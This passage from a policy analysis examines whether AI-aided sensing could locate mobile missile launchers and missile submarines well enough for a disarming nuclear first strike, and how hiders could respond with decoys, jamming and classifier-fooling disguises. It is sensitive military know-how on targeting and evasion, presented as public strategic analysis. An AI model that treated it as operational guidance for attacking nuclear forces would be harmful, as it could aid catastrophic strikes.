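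Radar satellites are now much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that one of these small satellites searches only about a hundredth of the area that a large one would have. Matching the large one's coverage would take about a hundred of them, at $500 million to $1 billion, so the cost of searching a given area has fallen much less than the cost of a satellite. The bigger gain is that having many satellites shortens the gaps between passes. AI could make the satellites cheaper still and help choose where to point each one next.

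To detect and identify missiles, AI can search far more data than human analysts can. The Pentagon's Project Maven, launched in 2017, used algorithms to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria, and a later research effort aimed to spot signs that North Korea and others were preparing to launch missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the hunt as a test bed that the United States, China and Russia use for bringing AI into their targeting.

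The difficulty is that launchers are rare and trucks are common. Suppose a region contains 1,000,000 truck-sized objects, of which 100 are launchers, and a detector catches 95 percent of the launchers. The usefulness of its alerts depends on how often it mistakes something else for a launcher:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
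| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | About 10 | 90% |

If there are 10,000 ordinary trucks for every launcher, as in the table, a detector that correctly dismisses 99.9 percent of them still produces ten false alerts per real launcher. Fetter and Sankaran give a harsher example, in which a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent produces about 100 false targets for each true one, which implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher. The false-alarm rate an attacker needs therefore depends on how much traffic there is and how much of it the attacker can rule out in advance, for instance because a road is too narrow for a launcher.

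A second look would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first look's. Another sensor with the same 95 percent detection rate and 0.1 percent false-alarm rate would cut the 1,000 false alerts to about one. It would also miss five of the real launchers that the first sensor found, leaving 90. But in practice the mistakes overlap, because a timber lorry that resembles a launcher in one image will probably resemble one in the next. They overlap less when the sensors measure different things, so there is good reason to use AI to combine radar, optical and radio data. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence* argues that a hider now has to defeat several kinds of sensor at once. Even so, a system that finds 90 of 100 launchers leaves ten that the attacker doesn't know about.

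The attacker then has to keep custody of each launcher. A launcher that nobody has seen for time *t*, and that can travel at speed *v*, may be anywhere within a circle of area π(*vt*)². If it has to stay on one road, it may be anywhere along a stretch of length 2*vt*. At 40 kilometres an hour, that gives:

| Time since last seen | Distance it could have gone | Area if it can go anywhere | Length of a single road |
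|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | About 140 km² | 13 km |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | About 1,260 km² | 40 km |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | About 5,030 km² | 80 km |

Most real cases fall between the last two columns. A loaded SS-25 launcher weighs more than 100 tons, so it can use only some roads and moves slowly off-road.

Faster analysis gives a launcher much less time to move before a missile arrives. If analysts need 30 minutes to recognise a launcher and the attacking missile takes another 30 to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area falls to about 1,340 square kilometres, and the missile's flight time accounts for nearly all the remaining uncertainty. The United States could in theory send the missile a new location during flight, but it has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive one, partly because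 an enemy might interfere with the signal.

The alternative is to fire enough warheads to destroy the launcher wherever it has gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes between several and a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can take other roads or drive off them. China's 132 intercontinental mobile launchers would require 528 warheads at four each and 1,584 at a dozen each, which is more than the roughly 1,370 on deployed US missiles. A drone already overhead would need only one small weapon, since launchers have little protection against even conventional bombs, but it would first have to survive there.

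### What the models assume

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press made the best-known case that technology is helping the side hunting for nuclear forces. They used unclassified models and geographical analysis to argue that accurate weapons had made silos less protective, and that radar satellites, drones and other sensors were making forces harder to conceal. They were more cautious about mobile missiles. In their summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they acknowledged that finding concealed forces, particularly mobile ones, "remains a major challenge".

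Two MIT scientists, Carr and MacDonald (2018), objected that Lieber and Press had listed trends that all favoured the seeker without comparing them with what the hider might do. Lieber and Press replied that they accepted the importance of countermeasures, but that hiding had become much harder. Launcher crews once had little to fear deep inside their own country, and now had to time their movements around a growing number of radar satellites. (Another reply, by Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, concerned American missile submarines and has little bearing on launchers.)

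Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to time those movements. A research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* explains why even short gaps in coverage matter. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can know when none is overhead. In a gap of tens of minutes, the crew can drive tens of kilometres and hide again before the next pass. The attacker has then lost the launcher for as long as it stays hidden, however sharp the images are. The proposal's findings were tentative, and the argument depends on the crew knowing about every sensor that might detect the launcher, including stealth drones and buried sensors, which don't follow a predictable schedule.

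In *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald (2021) estimated what it would take to close the gaps. He simulated different constellations of radar satellites, modelled how the area where each launcher could be grew between sightings, and calculated the attack needed to cover that area. Tracking required at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars. He found that several cheap countermeasures would defeat the system, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to threaten mobile missiles in any meaningful way.

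Progress in AI could make this cost estimate too high. If AI made military hardware ten times cheaper, as Pimpale forecasts, the constellation would cost a few tens of billions of dollars, which the United States could easily afford. The argument that the hider has the advantage would then depend almost entirely on the countermeasures.

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), the Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin had reached a more mixed conclusion about China's DF-31 missiles. He doubted that a constellation of radar satellites the United States was then proposing could track the launchers persistently if China took relatively simple countermeasures. But he didn't think the missiles were sure to survive, because an attacker with as many warheads as the United States can tolerate a lot of uncertainty about where its targets are. Long and Green point out that Li considered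 only radar satellites and left out intercepted communications, ground sensors and stealth drones.

The most worrying public estimate for China comes from *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It uses a model that another Chinese scholar, Wu Riqiang, developed in 2020. Wu's model assumes that in a crisis China would send its mobile launchers from their garrisons to underground sites, which would give American sensors several chances to detect them.

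CSIS calculates that no more than two or three of China's silo missiles would survive an American first strike in 2035, even if China had filled its new silos with missiles already fitted with warheads. Mobile launchers would fare very badly if attacked in their normal peacetime state. More would survive if they were on high alert, but in the 2030s that would be at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them.

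The silo estimate assumes that China doesn't launch its missiles before the American warheads arrive. The mobile estimate assumes that American sensors keep improving and that a cautious Chinese planner would expect some warheads to fail. The chance of detecting a launcher is an input to the model, so the results don't show whether AI will raise it. Small changes in that chance have large effects. With China's present force of 132 launchers, lowering the chance of finding and destroying each one from 90 to 80 percent would double the average number of survivors from 13 to 26.

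Even if CSIS is right, the strike would limit damage without disarming China, since each surviving warhead would have a yield of 425 kilotons. CSIS also doubts that the United States could carry out the strike as modelled. Washington would want to keep about half of its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and the rest would not be enough. Conventional cruise missiles could make up part of the difference, but a war over Taiwan might already have used up many of them, and they lack the range to hit silo fields deep inside China.

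### Iran's launchers and Russia's bombers

Two operations in 2025 provided the first good evidence in years on attacks against forces like these. In Operation Rising Lion, Israel attacked Iran's mobile missile launchers and storage sites. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves of retaliation, but only tens in the next waves. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's prewar force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles.

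Israel's hunt for Iranian missile launchers was far more successful than the Scud hunt, which supports Long and Green's view that preparation and high stakes make a large difference. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence, had infiltrated the Iranian military and had smuggled attack drones into the country. It also had enough control of the air for aircraft and drones to wait over an area until a launcher appeared. CSIS warns that the United States couldn't count on that much control of the air in a war with China.

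The operation is much less encouraging as a model for a disarming strike. If Israel's figures are right, about 240 launchers survived. Iran's rate of fire fell by more than a third, presumably because attacks had blocked storage sites and made crews afraid to come out. For Israel, that was nearly as good as destroying the launchers. It wouldn't be against nuclear missiles, because each surviving crew would only have to fire once. Israel could also attack over many days while Iran was shooting back, but a state trying to disarm a nuclear opponent would have to hit almost everything at the start.

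In Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's security service spent 18 months planning an attack on Russian bombers with small drones launched from cargo trucks inside Russia. CSIS says the drones successfully targeted 40 aircraft and cites expert estimates that the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's operational strategic bombers. The attack showed that a cheap weapon can destroy an expensive nuclear delivery system if someone can smuggle it close enough. But the bombers were standing in the open on airfields, so the attack didn't involve finding a hidden target.

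CSIS attributes the two successes to covert preparation, infiltration and precise weapons, not to AI, so they are weak evidence that AI can find launchers. They do suggest that an attacker might need less help from AI than the satellite models imply, because an agent who knows where a launcher will go can replace much of the searching. The Strategy Bridge's *The Intersection of Cyber and Nuclear War* similarly argues that mobile missiles need frequent communications and that spotters and disloyal insiders can get close to them. An AI system could use a tip about where a launcher is going to decide which few roads to watch.

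### How a hider could respond

Satellites can't see a launcher in a tunnel, but a tunnel has a limited number of entrances, and an attacker that knows where they are can watch them or try to block them. CSIS notes that the United States has shown it can deny access to deeply buried sites with conventional weapons. Tunnels therefore protect launchers best when there are many exits and the attacker hasn't found them all.

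Changing how crews operate may be the cheapest way to protect mobile missiles. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that existing studies underestimate how survivable these missiles are because they implicitly assume that crews will operate them badly. In his model, simple changes of routine are enough to make the missiles survivable today. But a crew that moves only between satellite passes may be slow to leave a place the attacker has discovered, and a crew that stays off the radio may be slow to receive orders.

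Jamming could especially hurt the attacker, because radar is the only sensor that can search large areas at night and through cloud. If the defender can jam the radar satellites, the attacker has to wait for clear daylight. The Stanton proposal lists jammers and simple physical decoys as inexpensive ways to defeat radar tracking, though it leaves open whether every potential American adversary could obtain them.

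The hider can also disguise launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher would have looked exactly like a common semi-truck and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran argue that, even in the best satellite images, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of similar trucks on Soviet roads. Better image recognition would not help if the images showed no difference between the launcher and an ordinary truck. The attacker would have to find the launcher by other means, such as its radio traffic, its escorts or the base it came from.

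Decoys add false targets. If the hider in the earlier example builds ten decoys for each of its 100 launchers, and the detector can't tell them apart, it will flag about 950 decoys as well as the 95 launchers. Cutting the detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary trucks from 0.1 to 0.001 percent would not reduce the number of decoys it flags. Radio decoys could be cheaper still. Fetter and Sankaran think that a state could fairly easily deploy hundreds of fake transmitters for each real one, and that generative AI could supply them with convincing traffic.

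A hider can also attack the classifier. Small changes to an image, sometimes too subtle for a person to notice, can make a neural network misidentify the object in it. Some of these tricks work on physical objects, such as stop signs altered to fool self-driving cars. A trick that fools one network often fools others. China could therefore train its own launcher detector, work out which paint or panels defeat it, and hope that they also defeat the American one.

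China could only hope to fool the AI, because it couldn't test its attack against the real system, which might combine several sensors or change at any time. But defences against such attacks have a poor record. In 2020 researchers broke 13 defences that others had recently proposed. Neither attackers nor defenders have found a method that always works.

Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, replies that the easily fooled algorithms were early ones. Machine learning is best at finding subtle patterns in noise, and he expects it to improve with more data and computing power. He is probably right about images of launchers in ordinary conditions, which the seeker can collect for years. But a sensible hider will keep its best disguises for a war, so the seeker may have no examples of them to learn from.

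A target-recognition program can fail when conditions differ from those in its training. The U.S. Air Force trained one on images of a single missile from a slanting angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time but estimated its own success rate at 90 percent. Image recognition has improved greatly since the test became public in 2021, so the 25 percent figure is a poor guide to current systems. The program's overestimate of its accuracy is more worrying for an attacker, who might learn only after the strike that the program had been wrong.

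Deception can also be accidental. In 1991, Iraq's missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the software of the American Patriot missile defence. Engineers had to make 11 changes before the system worked properly against them. They had time because the war lasted weeks and the missiles were conventional.

AI could also make deliberate deception more convincing. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Edward Geist takes seriously the possibility that AI will be as useful for deceiving an opponent's sensors as for improving one's own. Combining several sensors helps the seeker because a crude decoy usually won't fool all of them. But AI might help a hider coordinate its decoys, vehicle movements and radio traffic so that radar, cameras and radio intercepts all give the same false picture. Press acknowledges the debate but adds that even people who doubt AI's value to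 the seeker concede that operators of nuclear forces will be less sure their weapons can survive.

The outcome will probably differ a lot between countries. Lieber and Press expect rich states to protect their forces more easily than poor ones, which seems right, since most of these countermeasures require money, space and technical skill. Russia and China have all three. North Korea is small and has weak air defences, so AI-assisted tracking would have the best chance of working there. However, Fetter and Sankaran warn that Russia or China might help North Korea fool American algorithms.

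## Can AI find missile submarines?

The Cold War gives more reason to doubt the survivability of missile submarines than that of mobile launchers, although submarines have the better reputation. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, the United States could find many of the Soviet missile submarines that entered the Atlantic and follow them, sometimes for a whole patrol. It lost much of that advantage once the Soviet Union changed its missiles and patrol areas. To restore it, AI would have to make it possible to find and follow quieter submarines, often in noisier seas.

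### How the United States followed Soviet submarines

The early Soviet nuclear-powered missile submarines were noisy, and they had to come fairly close to the United States because their missiles had a short range. Most were based in the western Soviet Union, so they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain on the way.

The US Navy detected Soviet submarines with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed. SOSUS made use of the deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean in which a submarine's noise can travel hundreds of miles and still be recognisable. Sound slows down as the water gets colder below the surface, then speeds up again further down as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the depth where they travel slowest, so a wave that strays above or below it bends back and stays in the channel.

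SOSUS could locate a submarine only roughly, so the Navy then sent patrol aircraft or an attack submarine, which is built to hunt ships and other submarines. Owen Coté, a historian of submarine warfare whom Long and Green quote at length, writes that attack submarines met the Soviet boats at the gap and sometimes trailed them until they went home. If an attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the Soviet boat again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with boats they were trailing.

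The Soviet Union responded with the Delta class, which entered service in the 1970s with missiles that could reach the United States from near the Soviet coast. The submarines no longer had to pass through the gap, and the Soviet navy could protect them in home waters known as bastions. These waters were too shallow for the deep sound channel, so American microphones couldn't pick up even the fairly loud Deltas from far away. Soviet submarines also became quieter. According to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025), the later Akula attack submarines were about as hard to detect as the American Los Angeles class.

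The Americans then moved their sensors closer. They towed long strings of microphones behind ships, developed seabed microphones that they could lay quickly around the bastions, and tried to pick up Soviet submarines as they left port. They also reportedly learned a lot about when and how the submarines patrolled by tapping Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

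Few outsiders believed this was possible. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it inconceivable that anyone could secretly trail a whole fleet for long, and civilian analysts were very sceptical when the US Navy said in the 1980s that it would hunt missile submarines in their bastions. The Soviets, who had a spy ring inside the Navy, seem to have taken the threat more seriously.

Jeremiah's confidence was never tested in war, and Long and Green claim only that many in the Navy thought they could target a substantial part of the Soviet force. Destroying that part would have limited damage without disarming the Soviet Union. The advantage also depended on geography and on Soviet mistakes, such as building noisy submarines and trusting undersea cables. But it lasted for years, because a navy needs a long time to replace its submarines even when it knows they are too loud.

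### Using AI to process sound

Sound is still the main way to find a submarine, because seawater blocks radar and, within a short distance, most light. Passive sonar, which only receives sound, picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Stefanick cites Chinese navy researchers who estimated how far away American sensors could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide passage from the East China Sea to the Pacific.

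| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Microphones towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large seabed array of the SOSUS type | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

The ranges vary so much because noise and sound propagation both change with place and season. Detecting a slow submarine might take a line of only two seabed arrays across the strait in good conditions, but 25 in poor ones.

AI can help find submarines by separating their faint machinery noise from the background and by combining recordings from many microphones. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines and found that only this use of AI would improve detection, though he called the improvement evolutionary. As a rough rule, the power of a sound in open water falls with the square of the distance, so software that could work with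 a signal four times weaker would double the detection range. That would halve the number of arrays needed to cover a strait.

Stefanick reports that background noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, has recently been rising about tenfold per decade as shipping increases. By the same rough rule, a tenfold rise cuts detection range by about two thirds, so AI would have to improve a lot just to maintain the same range. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is also shortening detection ranges in most of the areas it covers.

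False alarms are as much of a problem at sea as in the search for launchers. A sensor covering a large area makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour, and tracking software has to link the resulting alerts into paths. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that the software can lose its targets above a certain density of false alarms, however much computing power it has.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 kilometres. But a submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the submarine, so it can avoid the searcher. This makes active sonar more useful to a navy guarding its own waters, which doesn't need to hide its transmitters.

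### Wakes, lasers and magnetism

A submerged submarine stirs up turbulence and underwater waves, which can reach the surface some distance behind it. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the resulting changes in the surface. Chinese researchers who simulated this found that the chance of detection dropped sharply if the wind was strong or the submarine was slow or deep. Missile submarines usually patrol slowly and at depth.

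Pimpale still thinks wake detection is highly promising, because progress depends mainly on signal processing and a better understanding of the ocean, and AI could speed up both. He is right that AI might recognise patterns that people have missed, but it can't recover a wake that never reached the surface, and radar can't detect one under sea ice. Shallow bastions would make the method more useful, since submarines there can't go as deep. But attack submarines hunting in the same waters would be shallow too, and would often have to move faster than the boats they were looking for. Stefanick points out that the defender could use radar on drones to look for the attack submarines' wakes.

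Lasers can reach below the surface. A satellite fires pulses of light into the sea, and light that bounces off a hull returns sooner than light from deeper water. Pimpale gives a depth limit of about 200 metres and says China is working on reaching 500. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times in one pass, which takes about 2 kilowatts of laser power. That would cover only a line of ocean one laser spot wide. If each spot were 10 metres wide, searching a strip 10 kilometres wide would take a thousand times as much power, or 2 megawatts.

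Cloud also blocks lasers, and it covers 50 to nearly 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait on average. Pimpale replies that an attacker can choose a clear day. Suppose five submarines are far enough apart to have unrelated weather, and the sky above each is clear half the time. All five would be under clear sky about one day in 32, so an attacker might have to wait only a month. The wait would be useless if any submarine was too deep for the laser. AI could filter out false contacts such as whales, but it couldn't help the laser reach deeper or pass through cloud.

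A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect it from ten times as far away. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a missile submarine from a few hundred metres away. Quantum sensors, which use the extreme sensitivity of quantum states to small disturbances, might detect one from a few kilometres away, and perhaps from 10 kilometres at the theoretical limit.

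At those ranges the Earth's magnetic fluctuations are far stronger than the submarine's signal. AI could help subtract them, especially with readings from several sensors, but a defender could release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine. Quantum sensors could be useful across a strait, or for following a submarine that has already been found, but they are poorly suited to searching an ocean. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and stay within missile range of targets in Russia. Scanning that area once a day with a sensor range of 5 kilometres would take 10,000 aircraft drones in the air at all times, or 100,000 underwater drones.

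Some proposed sensors would be much harder to fool. Decoys would be of little use against gravity sensors, but these could detect a missile submarine only within a few hundred metres. Pimpale's most speculative proposal is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that no shielding can stop. Neutrinos pass through detectors almost as easily, which is why one existing detector uses about 50,000 tons of water. His idea for a vastly smaller one depends on a quantum effect that may not work.

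### Underwater drones

Drones can carry sensors closer to a submarine, which would help with nearly every method above. They are cheaper than attack submarines, and a navy can build them faster. But they would have difficulty keeping up with a missile submarine. Chinese naval researchers calculated that a large drone with an advanced hydrogen power system could travel 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour, or 2,780 kilometres at half that speed. It would run out of energy in about 30 hours at the higher speed and 12 days at the lower one, while a missile submarine can stay submerged for months.

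The drones could work in relays, but nobody would know in advance where each handover would happen. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call for a replacement over 10 kilometres and concludes that covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. At an illustrative $1 million each, the first 100,000 would cost $100 billion. If AI made them ten times cheaper, they would cost $10 billion, so cost might not rule out the scheme.

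Communication is a harder limit. Doubling the drones' communication range would cut the number needed to a quarter, but a louder signal is also easier for the submarine to detect. Small nuclear reactors would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick expects that quieting the reactors would make the drones nearly as large and expensive as attack submarines.

Stefanick also expected the software for long independent missions to mature slowly. AI can help most with this software, and AI has improved quickly enough that energy and communication now look like the more lasting obstacles. China is investing in underwater drones and in an ocean-sensing initiative called Transparent Oceans. Horowitz (2026) described both in testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, but warned that public information was too limited for firm conclusions.

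### Finding a submarine and keeping custody of it

A single detection goes out of date very quickly. Pimpale says a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern missile submarine within about 3.6 kilometres, an area of 41 square kilometres. If the submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, the number of depth charges needed to cover everywhere it might be grows like this, even with no overlap between them:

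| Time since last detected | Area where it could be | Depth charges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 310 km² | 8 |
| 6 hours | About 11,300 km² | About 275 |
| 24 hours | About 181,000 km² | About 4,400 |

An attacker therefore needs to track every submarine at the same time. Stefanick considers an example with five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million square kilometres. His assumptions favour the United States: it knows which fifth of the bastion each submarine is in, sends two attack submarines to each fifth, detects everything within 10 kilometres, has no false alarms, and meets no resistance.

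If the missile submarines stayed still, the Americans would find them all in 63 days. If the submarines moved around at random, the Americans would need about 180 days for a 95 percent chance of finding any particular one, because a submarine can move into water that has already been searched. The chance of finding all five in that time would be only about 77 percent. Doubling the detection range would halve these times, so even gradual progress in sonar would help, but searching for moving submarines would still take about three months, which is a long time in a crisis.

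After finding a submarine, the hunter has to stay with it. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, which the hunter has to work out by manoeuvring. To trail a submarine unnoticed for weeks, the hunter should be quieter and faster than its target. American submarines had that advantage over early Soviet ones, and Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain it over Russian or Chinese ones. Even if the United States had a 90 percent chance of trailing each of five submarines at a given moment, it would be trailing all five only 59 percent of the time.

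The defender is also looking for the hunters. If its sensors find hunters at three times the rate at which hunters find missile submarines, a hunter has a 75 percent chance of being found before it finds a submarine. The defender can raise that chance by adding seabed sensors or by sending its missile submarines past existing ones, so that the sensors can detect anything following them. American intelligence analysts called this second tactic "delousing" during the Cold War.

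AI that improves sonar would help both sides, but the defender is close to home, so it can connect sensors to shore by cable and repair its drones nearby. It can also play recordings of its own submarines from decoys. Russia advertises a decoy drone, the Surrogat, with a range of 1,400 kilometres. In shallow water, the high-frequency sounds that would distinguish a decoy from a real submarine fade with distance, so even better software may not be able to tell them apart.

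### Whose submarines are most exposed?

China's missile submarines are vulnerable to detection, more because so few are at sea than because they are noisy. US naval intelligence judged in 2009 that China's Type 094 was easier to detect than Russia's Akula. Chinese sources claimed that it was as quiet as the Los Angeles class, and they say later versions are quieter still. In 2018 James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress that Chinese missile submarines were quiet enough that the Navy could not be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun.

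China's geography resembles the Soviet Union's. Chinese submarines must pass through straits monitored by American and Japanese sensors to reach the open Pacific, or stay in protected waters such as the South China Sea. In peacetime, though, China may have only one missile submarine on patrol, and satellites can see the others in port. An American attack submarine waiting outside the port would then have to follow a single boat rather than search a bastion.

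AI seems most likely to help here, because better sonar processing could let the American submarine follow from further away, with less risk of detection or collision. China is trying to make this harder, and in 2017 announced plans to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) on underwater surveillance in the South and East China Seas. It could also send more submarines to sea in a crisis, so that the United States would again have to track several at once.

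Failing to find a Chinese submarine would also expose an attacker to less damage. It carries 12 missiles, probably with one warhead each. At the success rate Pimpale uses, today's American interceptors would let through fewer than one of the 12 on average, if there were no decoys and one interceptor's failure didn't make the next more likely. Even then, there would be about an even chance that at least one warhead would get through.

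Russia's newer Borei submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones. They can patrol under Arctic ice, and more of them are at sea. In Stefanick's example, the United States assigns ten attack submarines to Russia's bastions and ten to China's. It had only 50 attack submarines in service in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and in a war it would also want them to sink ships and protect supplies.

American missile submarines are probably the hardest to find. They are very quiet and can hide in the open ocean, so an attacker would have to search a wide area, which no known sensor can do. Each carries about 70 warheads on average, so missing even one would be disastrous for the attacker. The best chance of following one would come as it left port, but the United States can protect it there and drive off any submarines trying to trail it.

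British and French submarines are also quiet and patrol the open ocean, but each country usually has only one or two at sea. Britain has no other nuclear weapons, and France has only a small air-launched force besides its submarines. An attacker would have fewer submarines to find, but finding even one would be hard. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, which Stefanick cites as evidence that modern submarines have trouble detecting each other. By contrast, the American submarines that hit Soviet ones in 1970 had been following them.

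### What would settle the argument?

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, mainly because new technology will help protect them sooner than it helps anyone hunt them. Sanchez thinks a threat to forces that can survive today is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades, but those forces may not include China's. Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed with Nikita Lalwani by 80,000 Hours, stresses that an attacker would have to find every submarine at once while the other side jammed its sensors and used decoys. He doesn't rule out temporary vulnerability like that in the Cold War.

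Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, is more worried. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she suggests that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France could all lose the ability to hide their retaliatory forces in 20 to 25 years. She was sceptical about finding submarines until progress in quantum sensing made her less sure. Because of the cube law, that progress is a weak reason to expect whole oceans to become transparent, though quantum sensors might still expose submarines in straits. *Transparent Oceans?*, by an Australian team of Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, warns that countering new detection methods may be impossible.

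Pimpale accepts that no single sensor would be enough, but argues that a country with a large lead in AI could combine all the sensors within two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven. He aptly compares this delay to the Soviet Union's slow replacement of its noisy submarines. But a navy can change its patrol routes or deploy decoys much sooner than it can build submarines, and the combination he proposes would still need at least one sensor that works against a slow, deep submarine. He also argues that an attacker could tolerate missing a submarine or two if it had good missile defences or could block the order to fire. This argument is much more plausible for an attack on China than for one on the United States.

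The most useful evidence would be a test against a submarine moving slowly at its normal patrol depth and trying to hide. The results would have to include false alarms as well as detections, and how long the searchers could track several submarines at once. A quantum sensor that works at 6 kilometres in calm conditions would prove little about whether searchers could continuously track a submarine. It would be much more alarming if a group of drones followed a quiet submarine for a month without the crew noticing.

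Navies are likely to keep such results secret, but some of the preparations would be hard to hide. Tens of thousands of long-range drones would need factories and ports. Pimpale notes that a constellation of laser satellites would be useful mainly for finding submarines, so launching one would reveal a lot about a country's intentions.

The way navies operate their missile submarines may be the best public clue to whether those submarines can be found. Outsiders could see the Soviet retreat to bastions long before they learned how well the Americans had been trailing Soviet submarines. If the United States started escorting its missile submarines on patrol, or moved them closer to home, that would suggest it no longer trusted the open ocean to hide them. For now, its top naval shipbuilding priority is a new class of missile submarine, the Columbia, designed to operate alone in the open ocean.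 That is only modest reassurance, because the Navy chose the design years ago and would find it very expensive to change plans.

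## How certain must an attacker be that a first strike will work?

An attacker that could find nearly all of an opponent's launchers and submarines would still have to decide whether that was good enough to attempt a first strike. A handful of surviving warheads could destroy several cities, an outcome few political leaders would call a success. AI makes the judgement harder because it could help an attacker destroy a larger share of the weapons while adding new ways for the whole attack to fail at once.

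### What American leaders knew in the 1960s

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the United States had an enormous nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union. Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, recounts that American satellites had found only eight Soviet intercontinental missiles, and that President Kennedy considered a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces. Even eight missiles discouraged him, because he wasn't confident that the attack would destroy them all.

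In June 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated what a first strike could destroy in *Answers to Questions Relative to Berlin Contingency Planning* (1961). The American war plan covered about 1,000 installations connected with Soviet nuclear delivery. If the United States struck first, or had enough warning to launch all its alert forces, the Joint Chiefs expected those forces to destroy about 42 percent of the installations, including all 76 home airfields of the Soviet long-range bomber force and the known missile sites. The figure understates the effect of the full attack, because more American weapons would have followed the alert forces. But the Joint Chiefs could target only the missile sites they knew about, and some bombers might have left their home airfields before the attack arrived.

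Kennedy probably worried about more than surviving missiles. According to the National Security Archive, some White House staff thought the Pentagon's war plans were catastrophic and proposed a limited surprise attack instead. Kennedy knew of the proposal but was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons at all.

Later studies were no more encouraging. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's *Oral Presentation* (1963), prepared for the president by a secret group under the National Security Council, covered simulated wars in each year from 1964 to 1968, some starting with an American pre-emptive attack and others with a Soviet one. The group's final report described a "nuclear stalemate", according to the National Security Archive (2014).

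McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that analysts who called tens of millions of deaths "acceptable" lived in an "unreal world". In his view, real leaders would see in advance that a decision that led to losing even one of their cities would be a catastrophic blunder.

### How many launchers would survive?

Bundy's standard is extremely hard to meet. Suppose an attacker has the same chance *p* of destroying each of *n* hidden launchers, and that its success or failure against one has no bearing on the others. Then:

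average number of survivors = *n* × (1 − *p*)

chance that none survives = *p*ⁿ

For 50 launchers, this gives:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.8% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the chance of destroying each weapon from 90 to 95 percent halves the average number of survivors, which is a big gain for damage limitation. But the attacker still has only an 8 percent chance of completely disarming its opponent. Nearly all the improvement in that chance comes from the last few percentage points before 100, where progress is likely to be hardest.

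Adding launchers makes the attacker's task harder still. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of China's 132 intercontinental mobile launchers, about seven would survive on average, and the chance that none survived would be about 0.1 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of missing each launcher of no more than about 1 in 1,250.

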